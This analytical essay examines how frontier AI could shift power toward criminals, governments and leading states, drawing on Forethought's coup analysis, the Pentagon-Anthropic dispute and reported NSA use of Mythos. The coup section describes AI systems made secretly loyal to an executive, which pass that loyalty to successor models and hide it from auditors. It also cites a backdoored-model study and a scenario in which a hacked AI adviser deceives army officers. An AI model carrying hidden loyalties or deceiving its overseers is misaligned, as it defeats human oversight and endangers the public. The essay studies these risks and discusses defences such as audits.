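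The North Korean state itself commits crimes for profit. In 2025 Anthropic found North Korean workers using Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies under false pretences. They seemed unable to do basic technical tasks without it, and their salaries were meant to help fund the country's weapons programmes. If North Korea obtained a frontier model, a large criminal operation run by the state would have one too.

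### How a cartel followed an FBI official

One disturbing case of criminal surveillance did not involve frontier AI. In June 2025 the US Justice Department's Inspector General published an audit of how the FBI protects its work from modern surveillance. It says that in 2018 a person connected to the Sinaloa cartel told the FBI that the cartel had hired a hacker. The hacker watched people entering and leaving the US embassy in Mexico City and picked out an FBI assistant legal attaché. The hacker used the attaché's phone number to obtain call records and location data, and used the city's camera system to follow the attaché and identify the attaché's contacts. According to the FBI agent on the case, the cartel used the information to intimidate potential informants and witnesses, and killed some of them.

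The published account is short and partly second-hand, and it does not name the dead. If it is right, a criminal group had real power over witnesses and obstructed another country's police. The cartel could hurt people and somehow got access to phone records and cameras, and a better language model would not have supplied either capability. AI could now help a cartel watch many officials at once, since people are slow to review camera footage, but ordinary face-recognition software can do much of that work. Better protection for phone records and city cameras would do more to stop such a cartel than restrictions on frontier models.

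### Over whom their power grows

Cheap AI matters most for victims who used to be too small to be worth attacking. Suppose an attack costs $c$ and has a probability $p$ of producing a ransom $R$. It pays on average if

$$pR > c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad R > \frac{c}{p}.$$

If an attack costs $20,000 and one in ten succeeds, the criminal needs ransoms of more than $200,000 to profit. If AI cuts the cost to $2,000, ransoms above $20,000 are enough, and dental practices, small manufacturers and schools become profitable targets. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic also concludes from its cases that automation makes marginal targets worth attacking. The effect would be smaller if negotiating a ransom still took a person several days.

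For most individuals the harm is a loss of money. Someone who sees through a fake dating profile can close the app, and the fraudster then has no further power over them. Extortion with stolen data gives criminals something closer to lasting power, because they can keep the data after the victim pays. Europol cites reports that members of a criminal alliance that includes ShinyHunters harass their victims and may continue to threaten them after they pay a ransom.

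Local police struggle to catch criminals abroad, with or without AI. A detective investigating a cyberattack on a school usually has to ask other countries for evidence, and by the time they answer, the company holding the data may have deleted it. If one criminal with AI agents can attack dozens of organisations at once, police forces will get more cases they can't solve.

Whole states are much harder to dominate. In May 2022 Costa Rica declared a national emergency after the ransomware group Conti had attacked its finance ministry and other government bodies. Conti demanded up to $20 million and urged citizens to overthrow the government. The government refused to pay and stayed in office, and Conti broke up within weeks. The attack caused great disruption but gave Conti no control over the country. A frontier model might make such an attack easier, but it would not enable a gang to collect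 taxes, command an army or run a ministry.

Anthropic argues that AI has put criminals on an equal footing with states, since both now use the same advanced capabilities. That is plausible for ordinary network break-ins. If everybody can use the same models, the criminals' advantage comes from being willing to break the law and from choosing victims who defend themselves badly.

### What police and large firms gain

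Defenders also use AI, and some of the results are measurable. The US Treasury credited machine learning with helping to recover $1 billion in cheque fraud in the year to September 2024. Large firms have gained too. The Glasswing partners, for example, found flaws in their own software. Google now sells a system that finds weaknesses and fixes some automatically, although its announcement is not evidence of how well the system works.

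AI can also make criminals easier to watch. Anthropic's investigators could reconstruct whole operations from the company's records before banning the accounts and passing information to the authorities. This advantage disappears when a gang runs a model on its own hardware, so a restriction that pushed criminals to do that could leave the police with less information.

Large firms had become harder to extort even before these tools appeared. Many can restore encrypted files from backups, which is one reason gangs now threaten to publish data instead. Chainalysis found that ransom payments fell by 35% in 2024, from a record $1.25 billion the year before, even though attackers claimed more victims than ever. Police operations and victims' refusal to pay contributed to the fall.

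The police have had less success seizing profits. Europol estimates that authorities confiscate only about 2% of criminal proceeds, a share that has hardly changed. In its 2026 assessment, Europol urges police forces to adopt AI to close a "velocity gap" with criminals, which suggests that many have yet to do so. Europol also wants easier access to private data, so it has an interest in describing the gap as wide.

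Schools and small firms benefit from all this mainly when a supplier fixes the software they use. Software fixes would not have been enough to stop the attack on the British schools, in which the 3AM affiliate moved between machines with stolen administrator passwords and tools built into Windows. The schools needed someone to notice the intruder during the nine days before the attack was complete. An ordinary AI model might help with that, if a school can afford to have somebody act on the model's warnings.

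## Judging what a government gains over its own population

A government already has the taxes, police, prisons and army that a ransomware gang lacks. The limits on a ruler come mostly from other people. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. A deputy head of the intelligence service said he ignored Yoon's call to help arrest politicians. The special forces commander testified that he received an order to drag legislators out of the chamber and did not carry it out. The 190 legislators present voted to end martial law, and Yoon gave in about six hours after declaring it. If AI could do the jobs of the intelligence official and the commander, a future president might not need their consent.

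### How AI could make a coup easier

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the fullest case for this fear in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that uses AI in place of the human cooperation it would otherwise need. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies hardly ever have one, because soldiers there are loyal to institutions and expect other soldiers to be too.

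The argument assumes AI far better than any that exists today. This AI would outperform top human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and would control robots that can replace soldiers. According to the argument, such AI would create three dangers.

A government can gain an AI workforce that openly obeys a single leader. This can begin without anyone planning a coup. Armies and ministries replace staff with AI to save money or keep up with rivals, and somebody has to decide whose orders the systems follow. A president who is also commander-in-chief has a respectable reason to ask for obedient robots. The builders might train the robots to follow both the law and the president, without settling which comes first when the two conflict.

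Another danger is hidden loyalty. Suppose the chief executive of an AI company has replaced most of its researchers with AI systems. The executive could order these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive, and that generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors. Years later the army buys robots run by one of those successors. Its inspectors find nothing, because the company's AI is better at hiding the loyalty than theirs is at finding it. Researchers at Anthropic demonstrated a small version of this in 2024. They trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024, and ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Forethought accepts that doing this secretly to a major commercial model would be very difficult today, because it would take a lot of technical work, which colleagues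 would notice.

Finally, a few people might have abilities that nobody else has. Rising costs or a government-led merger could reduce the number of leading AI projects. Within each project, security rules could shut out ordinary employees while its leaders keep full access. Those leaders could use the AI to hack military robots, design weapons in secret, or plan a conventional takeover through elections and the courts.

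In one of Forethought's scenarios, plotters stage a coup without robots by hacking an AI adviser that most of an army's officers rely on. The adviser then tells all the officers at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This could work because officers tend to join the side they expect to win.

A simple calculation shows why it matters how many people a plotter needs. Suppose that a plan requires 20 commanders and officials, that each is 90% likely to obey, and that a single refusal ruins it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is

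$$0.9^{20} \approx 12\%.$$

If AI that always obeys replaces 15 of the officers, the chance rises to $0.9^{5}$, or about 59%. Human officers watch each other, so their decisions are not independent. Copies of one AI model would be even less independent because they would tend to decide alike, so an army of them might all refuse or all obey.

The paper describes heads of AI projects, heads of state and senior military officials as the most likely plotters. For hidden loyalties, its main concern is company executives. The claim that "states" will gain power is therefore imprecise. The winner could be a president acting against the rest of the state, or an executive who holds no public office, and soldiers and civil servants would lose power along with everybody else.

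### How power could concentrate without a coup

Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, for 80,000 Hours, adds economic dominance and interference with what the public knows, both of which are slower mechanisms.

The economic mechanism starts with large projects' need for workers. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Those people can strike, resign or complain to a newspaper. If AI does their work, more income goes to its owners and less to workers. Governments also lose a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy, educated people no longer provide most of the tax revenue. Forethought compares this to countries that rely on oil or mineral revenue, where governments often become less accountable because they do not depend on taxing the public.

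Hadshar uses an invented company, Apex, to illustrate interference with public knowledge. Apex supplies AI advisers to a powerful government council. When the president proposes to block Apex's merger with its rival, Paradox, the council's economic models predict collapse. Citizens ask their own AI assistants, which come from the same two companies, and get persuasive arguments for the merger. The proposal fails without anyone visibly breaking the law.

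This account is harder to test than the coup argument because power doesn't change hands on a single day. Its timing is also very uncertain. In the survey of AI researchers that Hadshar cites, respondents gave a 50% chance that AI could do every human task by 2047, but a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated only by 2116. She also describes developments that could spread power instead, such as strong competition between developers, or AI that makes governments more transparent and lets citizens participate more directly in decisions.

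### What security services already do with AI

The evidence about surveillance is much better. In 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and roughly 180,000 informants, together about one for every sixty inhabitants. People had to listen to the tapes and read the letters. A language model can read messages and transcripts for as long as someone pays for the computing, so a service needs far fewer people to follow each suspect.

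The best-documented case of automated surveillance is in Xinjiang, in western China. Police there use a system that combines data from checkpoints, cameras and phones and flags people as suspicious. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police app in 2019 and found that it told officers to investigate people for behaviour such as using too much electricity. According to a bulletin leaked to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", their name for the internment camps.

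Automated surveillance in Xinjiang began years before today's frontier models, and it took a great many people. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted advertisements for about 90,000 police jobs there in roughly a year. The software chose whom to investigate, but officers still had to knock on doors, make arrests and guard the camps. In this case automated surveillance made the police more effective at repression, but the government still depended on them.

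Surveillance may also help prevent protest in less extreme conditions. Martin Beraja and colleagues reported in 2023 that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The effect of the cameras is hard to separate from that of other police measures, but the result fits the fear that surveillance lets a government act before opponents can organise.

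A government can gain power over its own population without exclusive access to the best model. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to help develop and promote a tool for monitoring social media. The users claimed that the tool sent reports about protests to Chinese security services, and it appeared to run on a version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. A citizen's protection from such tools depends less on having an equally good model than on courts that will restrain the police and laws that limit what data the police may collect.

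Those laws can be weaker than people expect, even in a democracy. American agencies can buy location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and an official report declassified in 2023 warned that such data reveals a great deal. Most people kept some privacy when these records had to be searched by hand, because agencies had too few analysts. AI could remove that protection without any change in the law.

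### Whose cooperation a president would need

Suppose a president in a democracy tries what Yoon tried, but with exclusive access to the best existing model. The last column gives a rough judgement of what AI could do as of December 2026.

| People the president needs | How they could refuse | What AI would have to do instead | Could it do so now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers and lawyers | Resign or warn the press | Plan the operation and draft the decrees | Mostly, if it does not refuse |
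| Intelligence analysts | Work slowly or warn the targets | Find legislators from phone, camera and travel records | Mostly, if the service has the data |
| Telecoms engineers and broadcasters | Keep the networks running | Hack the networks or take over their operation | In part |
| Soldiers and police at parliament | Stand aside | Hold a building and detain people with robots | No |
| Commanders of other units | Defend parliament | Deceive them, or disable or outfight their forces | Deception might work for a few hours |
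| Judges and election officials | Rule against the president | Nothing; the president needs other people to ignore them | No |
| Civil servants and other workers | Strike | Do most of the work of government and the economy | No |

The model would help most with planning and with finding people. It would also let the president involve fewer aides, which would reduce the risk of a leak. But the plan would still depend on armed people, and Yoon's attempt failed partly because some officers would not use force.

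As of December 2026, no AI-enabled coup, successful or failed, has been recorded. The argument is a forecast about technology that does not yet exist. Historical coups can show why human cooperation matters, but not whether AI will replace it.

### Objections and replies

For now, armies seem to be adopting robots too slowly for any of this to happen soon, as many people would expect. Weapons take years to buy and test, and generals do not like equipment that may turn on them. Forethought replies that a war could speed up adoption, and that a plotter needs only a few battalions if the rest of the army stays out. Armies adopt software faster. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was about to move all its classified AI work away from one supplier within months of deciding to drop it.

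Courts and elections are a stronger protection than the coup scenarios sometimes suggest. South Korea's Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, and voters then chose his successor. But a leader can weaken democracy by mostly legal means. Governments have many powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff, and cheap AI could let a president investigate every opponent's taxes while leaving allies alone. Each investigation might be lawful, so a court might never hear a case that reveals the pattern.

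Rival holders of AI can also keep each other in check. Several companies are near the frontier, and open-weight models are only months behind, so no president has a monopoly on capable AI. That would change if one project used AI to speed up its own research and pulled far ahead, or if a government merged the projects into one. Even now, a newspaper could use a rival model to find a pattern of selective tax investigations, but the model could not stop physical force such as an armoured vehicle.

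A model that refuses to help with an abuse of power may be a better safeguard than a conscript, because a government can make a conscript comply by threatening his family. However, a president could demand a version that does not refuse, or split the plan into tasks that look harmless. Developers also find it hard to define how a model should behave in a constitutional crisis, when two authorities each claim the other is breaking the law.

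The last objection is that fear of a coup could lead to more government control. A government might take over AI companies for fear that an executive could become too powerful, creating the single project that Forethought considers most dangerous. Forethought therefore advises against centralising AI development unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. That advice is sensible, but the exception leaves a lot to the government's judgement, and a government that wants control can always name another risk. Checks that divide authority between several bodies are less open to this objection than checks that give one body more authority.

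### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see everyone's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points between five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

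The experts' average estimate of the probability of a catastrophe from what the study calls power centralisation was 18% if governments and companies took no new measures (95% confidence interval 12% to 25%). It fell to 11% if they took practical, cost-effective ones. The estimate for competition between AI developers fell further, from about 17% to 7%. One expert said that the organisations developing AI are often also the best placed to capture its benefits, which is hard to reverse by technical means. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8%.

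The 18% is for a category that covers any concentration of power and resources, including in companies, and the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so it is not the probability of a coup. A catastrophe could mean lasting authoritarian rule, but also a financial loss of more than $100 billion. The researchers add that their experts were not trained forecasters, that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The study is good evidence that many specialists take the concentration of power seriously, but it provides little evidence of how likely any particular route to it is.

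### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed who sets limits on a security service's use of AI. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks. The company refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded "all lawful use" without these exceptions. Buying data about citizens can be lawful, so the two positions could permit quite different kinds of surveillance.

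Anthropic did not give way, and on 27 February President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove the company from the government's supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared it a "supply chain risk" under two laws. The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in their work for the department. Anthropic challenged the two declarations in separate courts.

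The company won in California, where Judge Rita Lin ruled in its favour at an early stage on 26 March and the court set the declaration aside on 27 August. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a product, and the court held that this does not describe a supplier enforcing its contract in good faith. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court also found unconstitutional retaliation against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

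The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the government from the start. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, it refused to suspend the second declaration while the case continued, because the country was in an active military conflict and the harm to Anthropic was mainly financial. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The law in this case covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulation, even if the motive is good.

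The Pentagon feared that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation and cause deaths. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises its evidence. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude and met with refusals, and Anthropic had described a possible operation as a breach of its terms of use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. The government had also dropped its claim that the company could alter the model after delivery, but the court's majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA also requires malicious intent.

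The two decisions are legally compatible. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions. The government had to win only one of the cases to keep Anthropic out of Pentagon work, although the rest of the federal government may still use Anthropic's products.

The case was still open in late November. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear it. A week later, 17 former senior national security officials filed a brief supporting the company. They argued that the ruling would let this and later administrations punish any company that "falls out of favor" (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The administration replied that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek,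 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The two courts decided only how the Pentagon may treat a supplier that refuses to let its AI be used for mass surveillance, not whether the Pentagon may use AI that way. So for now, a developer can refuse to take part, but it may lose much of its government business and cannot stop a security service from going to a competitor.

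The Pentagon has a reasonable argument, since voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, and soldiers need equipment that works when they use it. But the ruling is a problem for anyone worried about coups. Forethought wants autonomous military AI that will sometimes refuse an order even when a commander insists it is legal, and the appeals court has now accepted a supplier's power to build in refusals as a reason to exclude that supplier. A model that refused only unlawful orders would in principle satisfy the demand for "all lawful use", but the Pentagon and the developer could still disagree about which orders are lawful.

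### Whether the proposed checks would work

Forethought's proposed rules for government use include AI systems that follow the law, a ban on partisan use of government AI, and military command structures in which no single person controls enough AI systems to stage a coup. Forethought hopes that contracts will help to enforce such rules, because a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own. But a government can drop the supplier instead, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, whose products it also barred contractors from using in Pentagon work. A contract is therefore a weak limit on a customer with so much power over the supplier, and a statute would be harder to escape.

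Dividing command is more promising, because a machine that needs approval from several officers will not act on one person's order. Governments may resist this at the highest level. An American president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's approval, and the remaining safeguard is that people have to carry out the order. Fully automating the forces would remove that safeguard unless the designers built in a replacement.

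Audits for hidden loyalties have had at least one encouraging trial. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the objective was. Three found it. The fourth, which could use the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not. This supports Forethought's view that auditors need access to a model's internals and training data. But the objective was fairly simple, and no superior AI was trying to hide it. An auditor must also be independent of the person whose power it is meant to check. The Commerce Department's testing centre is small, and its independence from the White House is in doubt. Even with enough expertise, it would be better placed to expose a disloyal company than a president who wanted obedient AI.

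Buying from several suppliers is another defence against disloyal companies. If three firms build an army's systems independently, a hidden loyalty in one firm's products does not give its executive control of the whole army, and the other firms' models may help to expose it. The Pentagon gave up one possible supplier when it excluded Anthropic. Having several suppliers does little to check a head of state, though, because they may all have to build to the same chain of command. It can even strengthen the government, since a supplier that refuses an order is easier to replace. The best number of suppliers therefore depends on whether a disloyal company or the president seems the greater danger.

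A legislature can make rules for both. Congress could settle the substance of the Pentagon dispute by writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law, or by openly declining to, and either would have more democratic authority than a contract between a company and a ministry. To supervise the result, Congress would need staff who understand the systems, the right to see what the agencies use, and AI good enough to check what the agencies tell it. For this reason, Forethought recommends giving legislators access to advanced AI for planning and analysis. Secrecy makes supervision harder, since the administration has not published its framework for reviewing new models. Party loyalty does too, because a majority that supports the president may prefer not to investigate.

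## Judging what a state gains over other states

In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin. The United States was then the only country with nuclear weapons, but its monopoly did not deter the blockade, which lasted almost a year, or stop the first Soviet bomb test in August 1949. A four-year lead in nuclear weapons gave the United States little control over the Soviet Union. Some people think a lead of a few months in AI could do more, because AI, unlike a nuclear bomb, may be able to design better AI.

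### The argument for a decisive strategic advantage

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the "dominance doctrine", the belief that the first state or company to build superintelligence would get a decisive strategic advantage. According to this doctrine, the leader's AI becomes able to do most AI research, so progress no longer has to wait for human experts. The doctrine also holds that the leader keeps extending its lead because its AI is the best at this research.

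The leader then uses this AI workforce to develop weapons. Supporters expect missile defences that could stop a nuclear attack, cyberattacks that prevent an enemy from retaliating, coordinated drone swarms, and a huge increase in factory output. With these, the leader could shut down every other AI programme by force or threats, which would make its lead permanent.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known version of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thinks a lead of only months could be decisive, because AI might go from roughly human level to far beyond it in that time. He proposes that the United States offer China a deal once American victory is clear. China would accept limits on the spread of AI in return for a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference.

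The argument depends on the leader being able to control what it builds. Many people who fear superintelligence agree that progress could be very fast, but expect humans to lose control, in which case no state wins. Others expect AI to take over much human work without giving any country the means to defeat all the rest. This last disagreement is largely about whether AI will speed up AI research enough to turn a small lead into a large one.

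### What a six-month lead is worth

Six months is a realistic lead, since most estimates put the best Chinese models about that far behind the best American ones. Suppose that a rival follows exactly the same path as the leader, six months later. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is ahead by a factor of

$$2^{6/4}\approx 2.8.$$

The ratio of the leader's capability to the rival's will be the same in five years. If we measure capability by the length of task a model can complete, the leader's model can do 16-hour tasks when the rival's can do tasks of just under six hours.

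Under this kind of growth, capability rises by the same percentage every month. If AI does the research, however, better AI might raise the percentage too. In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to capability $C$, which gives

$$\frac{dC}{dt}=\frac{C^2}{k},\qquad C(t)=\frac{k}{T-t}.$$

Here $k$ is a constant and $T$ is the date on which the formula gives an infinite result, so real growth has to depart from it before then. A leader who is $L$ months ahead has an advantage of

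$$\frac{C(t)}{C(t-L)}=1+\frac{L}{T-t}.$$

| Months left before $T$ | Six-month lead if capability grows as $1/(T-t)$ | Six-month lead under steady doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 7 | 2.8 |

Until a little over three months before $T$, the lead is smaller than it would be under steady doubling. A rival could therefore watch the gap for years without alarm, then have only weeks to react.

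AI can help with research without making growth faster than exponential. Research gets harder as the easy ideas run out, and if the difficulty rises as fast as AI's help does, growth stays exponential and the leader stays ahead by the same factor. Research can also be limited by the computing power needed for experiments. AI might design better chips and speed up their production, but new chip factories take years to build.

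### What the evidence up to 2026 suggests

So far the data look much more like steady doubling than hyperbolic growth. Amadori and colleagues cite measurements by the research group METR showing that the length of task AI could complete rose from 30 seconds in March 2023 to 15 minutes in February 2025. That is a thirtyfold increase in 23 months, or a doubling every 4.7 months. The estimate for 2026 is a doubling about every four months, so growth has sped up slightly at most. If task length had followed $1/(T-t)$ over those 23 months, it would have become infinite within another month. Epoch AI's index has also risen steadily since September 2024.

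This does not rule out a later change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains how one could happen suddenly even if AI keeps growing at the same rate. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking that AI systems can do grows more than 500 times as fast. As long as AI does a tiny share of research, its growth barely affects total research effort. If humans supply 100 units of effort, growing by 5% a year, and AI supplies 0.1 units, growing tenfold each year, the total rises by 6% in the first year, 13% in the second, 79% in the third and 420% in the fourth.

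There are signs that AI is doing more of the work of building AI. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Claude was helping to build itself much faster than expected, and called for the option of slowing or halting AI development, according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. This is a developer's account of its own work. If it is right, the step the argument depends on has begun, but public measurements do not yet show the predicted runaway growth.

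### Whether better AI would defeat a nuclear power

If research speeds up so much that a century of technological progress takes a decade, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts, a six-month lead in AI would be worth about five years of ordinary progress. The F-22's twelve-year lead over China's stealth fighter did not let the United States dominate China. A five-year lead in every technology would be a bigger advantage than a lead in one aircraft, but progress would be uneven. The paper predicts that mathematics and computer science will speed up most, and that fields that need slow or expensive experiments will speed up less. Those fields probably include weapons development, which needs a lot of physical testing.

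Aschenbrenner thinks the leader's military advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. That sets a very high standard for the attacker. Suppose a country has 200 warheads left after a surprise attack and the leader's defences stop each one with a probability of 99%, independently of the others. The chance of stopping them all is

$$0.99^{200}\approx 13\%,$$

and on average two cities would be hit. The leader also could not test its defences against a real attack before relying on them.

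Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025) that even with very capable AI, a state would struggle to find and destroy all of a rival's submarines and mobile launchers, or to build a nearly perfect missile defence. AI could also help the weaker side hide its launchers, for example with decoys and false signals. But nuclear deterrence protects a country only from attacks serious enough to make a nuclear response believable, which excludes acts such as reading its diplomats' email. A lead in AI could therefore bring a state many smaller gains without making it dominant.

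### How quickly a state can use its lead

Armies and spy agencies also need time to start using a new model. If one state gets a model six months before its rival but takes nine months to start using it, while the rival takes three, both start in the same month.

The US government had trouble of this kind with Mythos. In April 2026, CISA, the agency that protects civilian government networks, did not have the model, although the NSA reportedly did, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Two months later, technology chiefs at federal agencies still lacked clear White House directions on how to get and use it, as Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*. Intelligence agencies also had too few of Nvidia's latest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others, though Mythos could run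 on older chips, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, which relayed New York Times reporting. The White House approved $9 billion for new chips, subject to congressional approval.

The Army has moved faster. In April its cyber command began developing AI agents for a few jobs, and by October it was planning a whole defensive team of them. Its commander said that a person still checked all their work and that the command would loosen this control gradually, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*. This is sensible, but the checks limit how much of the AI's speed the Army can use. Horowitz's point about the difficulty of reorganising applies here, though software needs far less reorganisation than aircraft carriers did, and a war would make commanders less patient.

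### Sabotage, theft and the deterrence proposal

Rivals can try to stop a leading state before it pulls further ahead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang base a proposal on this possibility. They accept that sole possession of superintelligence could give a state overwhelming power, and conclude that rivals would sabotage any project that came close to it. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

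A worried state would first spy on the project. It could then use hackers or insiders to secretly sabotage training runs, attack data centres or their power supply more openly, and, as a last resort, bomb them. If every state knows its rivals can do this, none should expect a bid for dominance to succeed, so none should try. Under this proposal, governments would make deterrence more stable by agreeing which actions would provoke which responses, keeping data centres away from cities and allowing some inspection.

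Critics doubt that the threat would work. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a rival could miss a breakthrough, or attack because it wrongly believed one had happened. A better training method may leave no trace outside the laboratory, unlike a nuclear test, which is hard to hide. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), questioned the analogy with nuclear deterrence and warned about escalation. The threat is meant to prevent war, but bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start one.

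Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence does not require perfect knowledge. That is fair, because a leader who thinks sabotage is likely may still hold back. But the growth arithmetic makes the timing problem worse. If capability grows as $1/(T-t)$, a six-month lead looks harmless a year before $T$, so a rival would have to attack based on a forecast.

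Sabotage also only delays its target. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran later enriched far more uranium than before. However, a state that is six months behind can draw level by delaying the leader for six months, though it might then need to sabotage the leader again to stay level.

A state that stole the leading state's model weights would immediately have an equally good model, but if it had less compute, as China does, it could run fewer copies. If those copies were doing AI research, its research would be slower, and it would soon fall behind again unless it kept stealing. The leader's data centres therefore protect its lead for longer than the secrecy of any one model does.

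### The NSA's reported use of Mythos

The NSA's reported use of Mythos is the strongest current case of a state using a restricted model against other states, but nearly all the evidence for it comes from anonymous sources.

On 19 April 2026, Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) cited two sources who said the NSA was using Mythos Preview. One said use of the model was spreading within the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA and had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Axios did not know what the NSA was using the model for. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026).

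In May the New York Times reported that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles had personally approved a deal for Anthropic to supply the NSA. According to The Decoder, the contract was not yet final but barred the model from processing Americans' data.

In June, the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the arrangement, reported that the NSA was using Mythos "for offensive cyber operations" and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. Its sources did not know whether the engineers were helping with live operations. Tom's Hardware and TechSpot relay a source's view that the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. Curry (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, more cautiously reports that the NSA tried Mythos on its own systems, then on Microsoft's, and then began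 to explore offensive uses.

Senator Mark Warner made a misleading claim at a hearing on 11 June, when he said that Mythos had needed only hours to break into nearly all of the government's classified systems. He attributed this to the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd. An unnamed official then told the Associated Press that agencies had been testing their own defences. According to SecurityWeek, which carried the story, the official said that Mythos found certain flaws within hours but had not necessarily exploited them in that time. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, notes that nobody claimed an outsider had got in.

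| Claim | Who made it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA has used Mythos | Unnamed sources; Senator Warner, at second hand | Several consistent reports, no public confirmation from the agency |
| Mythos found flaws in classified US systems within hours | An unnamed official | Unconfirmed |
| The NSA uses Mythos for offensive operations | Unnamed sources of the Financial Times | Unconfirmed |
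| The NSA wants access to "all" AI models | Its deputy director, in August | On the record |
| Army Cyber Command applies AI agents to missions that include attacking networks | Its commander, in October | On the record, without naming the models |

DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, adds that the NSA has a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme, though its deputy director did not say which companies take part. Because the NSA attacks foreign networks, it probably wants access to these models for more than defence, but the article does not confirm the Financial Times report.

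No public evidence shows whether Mythos has got the NSA into any foreign network, how much time it has saved, or whether the agency's existing tools would have worked as well. Successful spying stays secret, so the lack of public results does not show that the model failed. But the NSA was already very good at hacking, so it probably gains less from Mythos than a weaker agency would.

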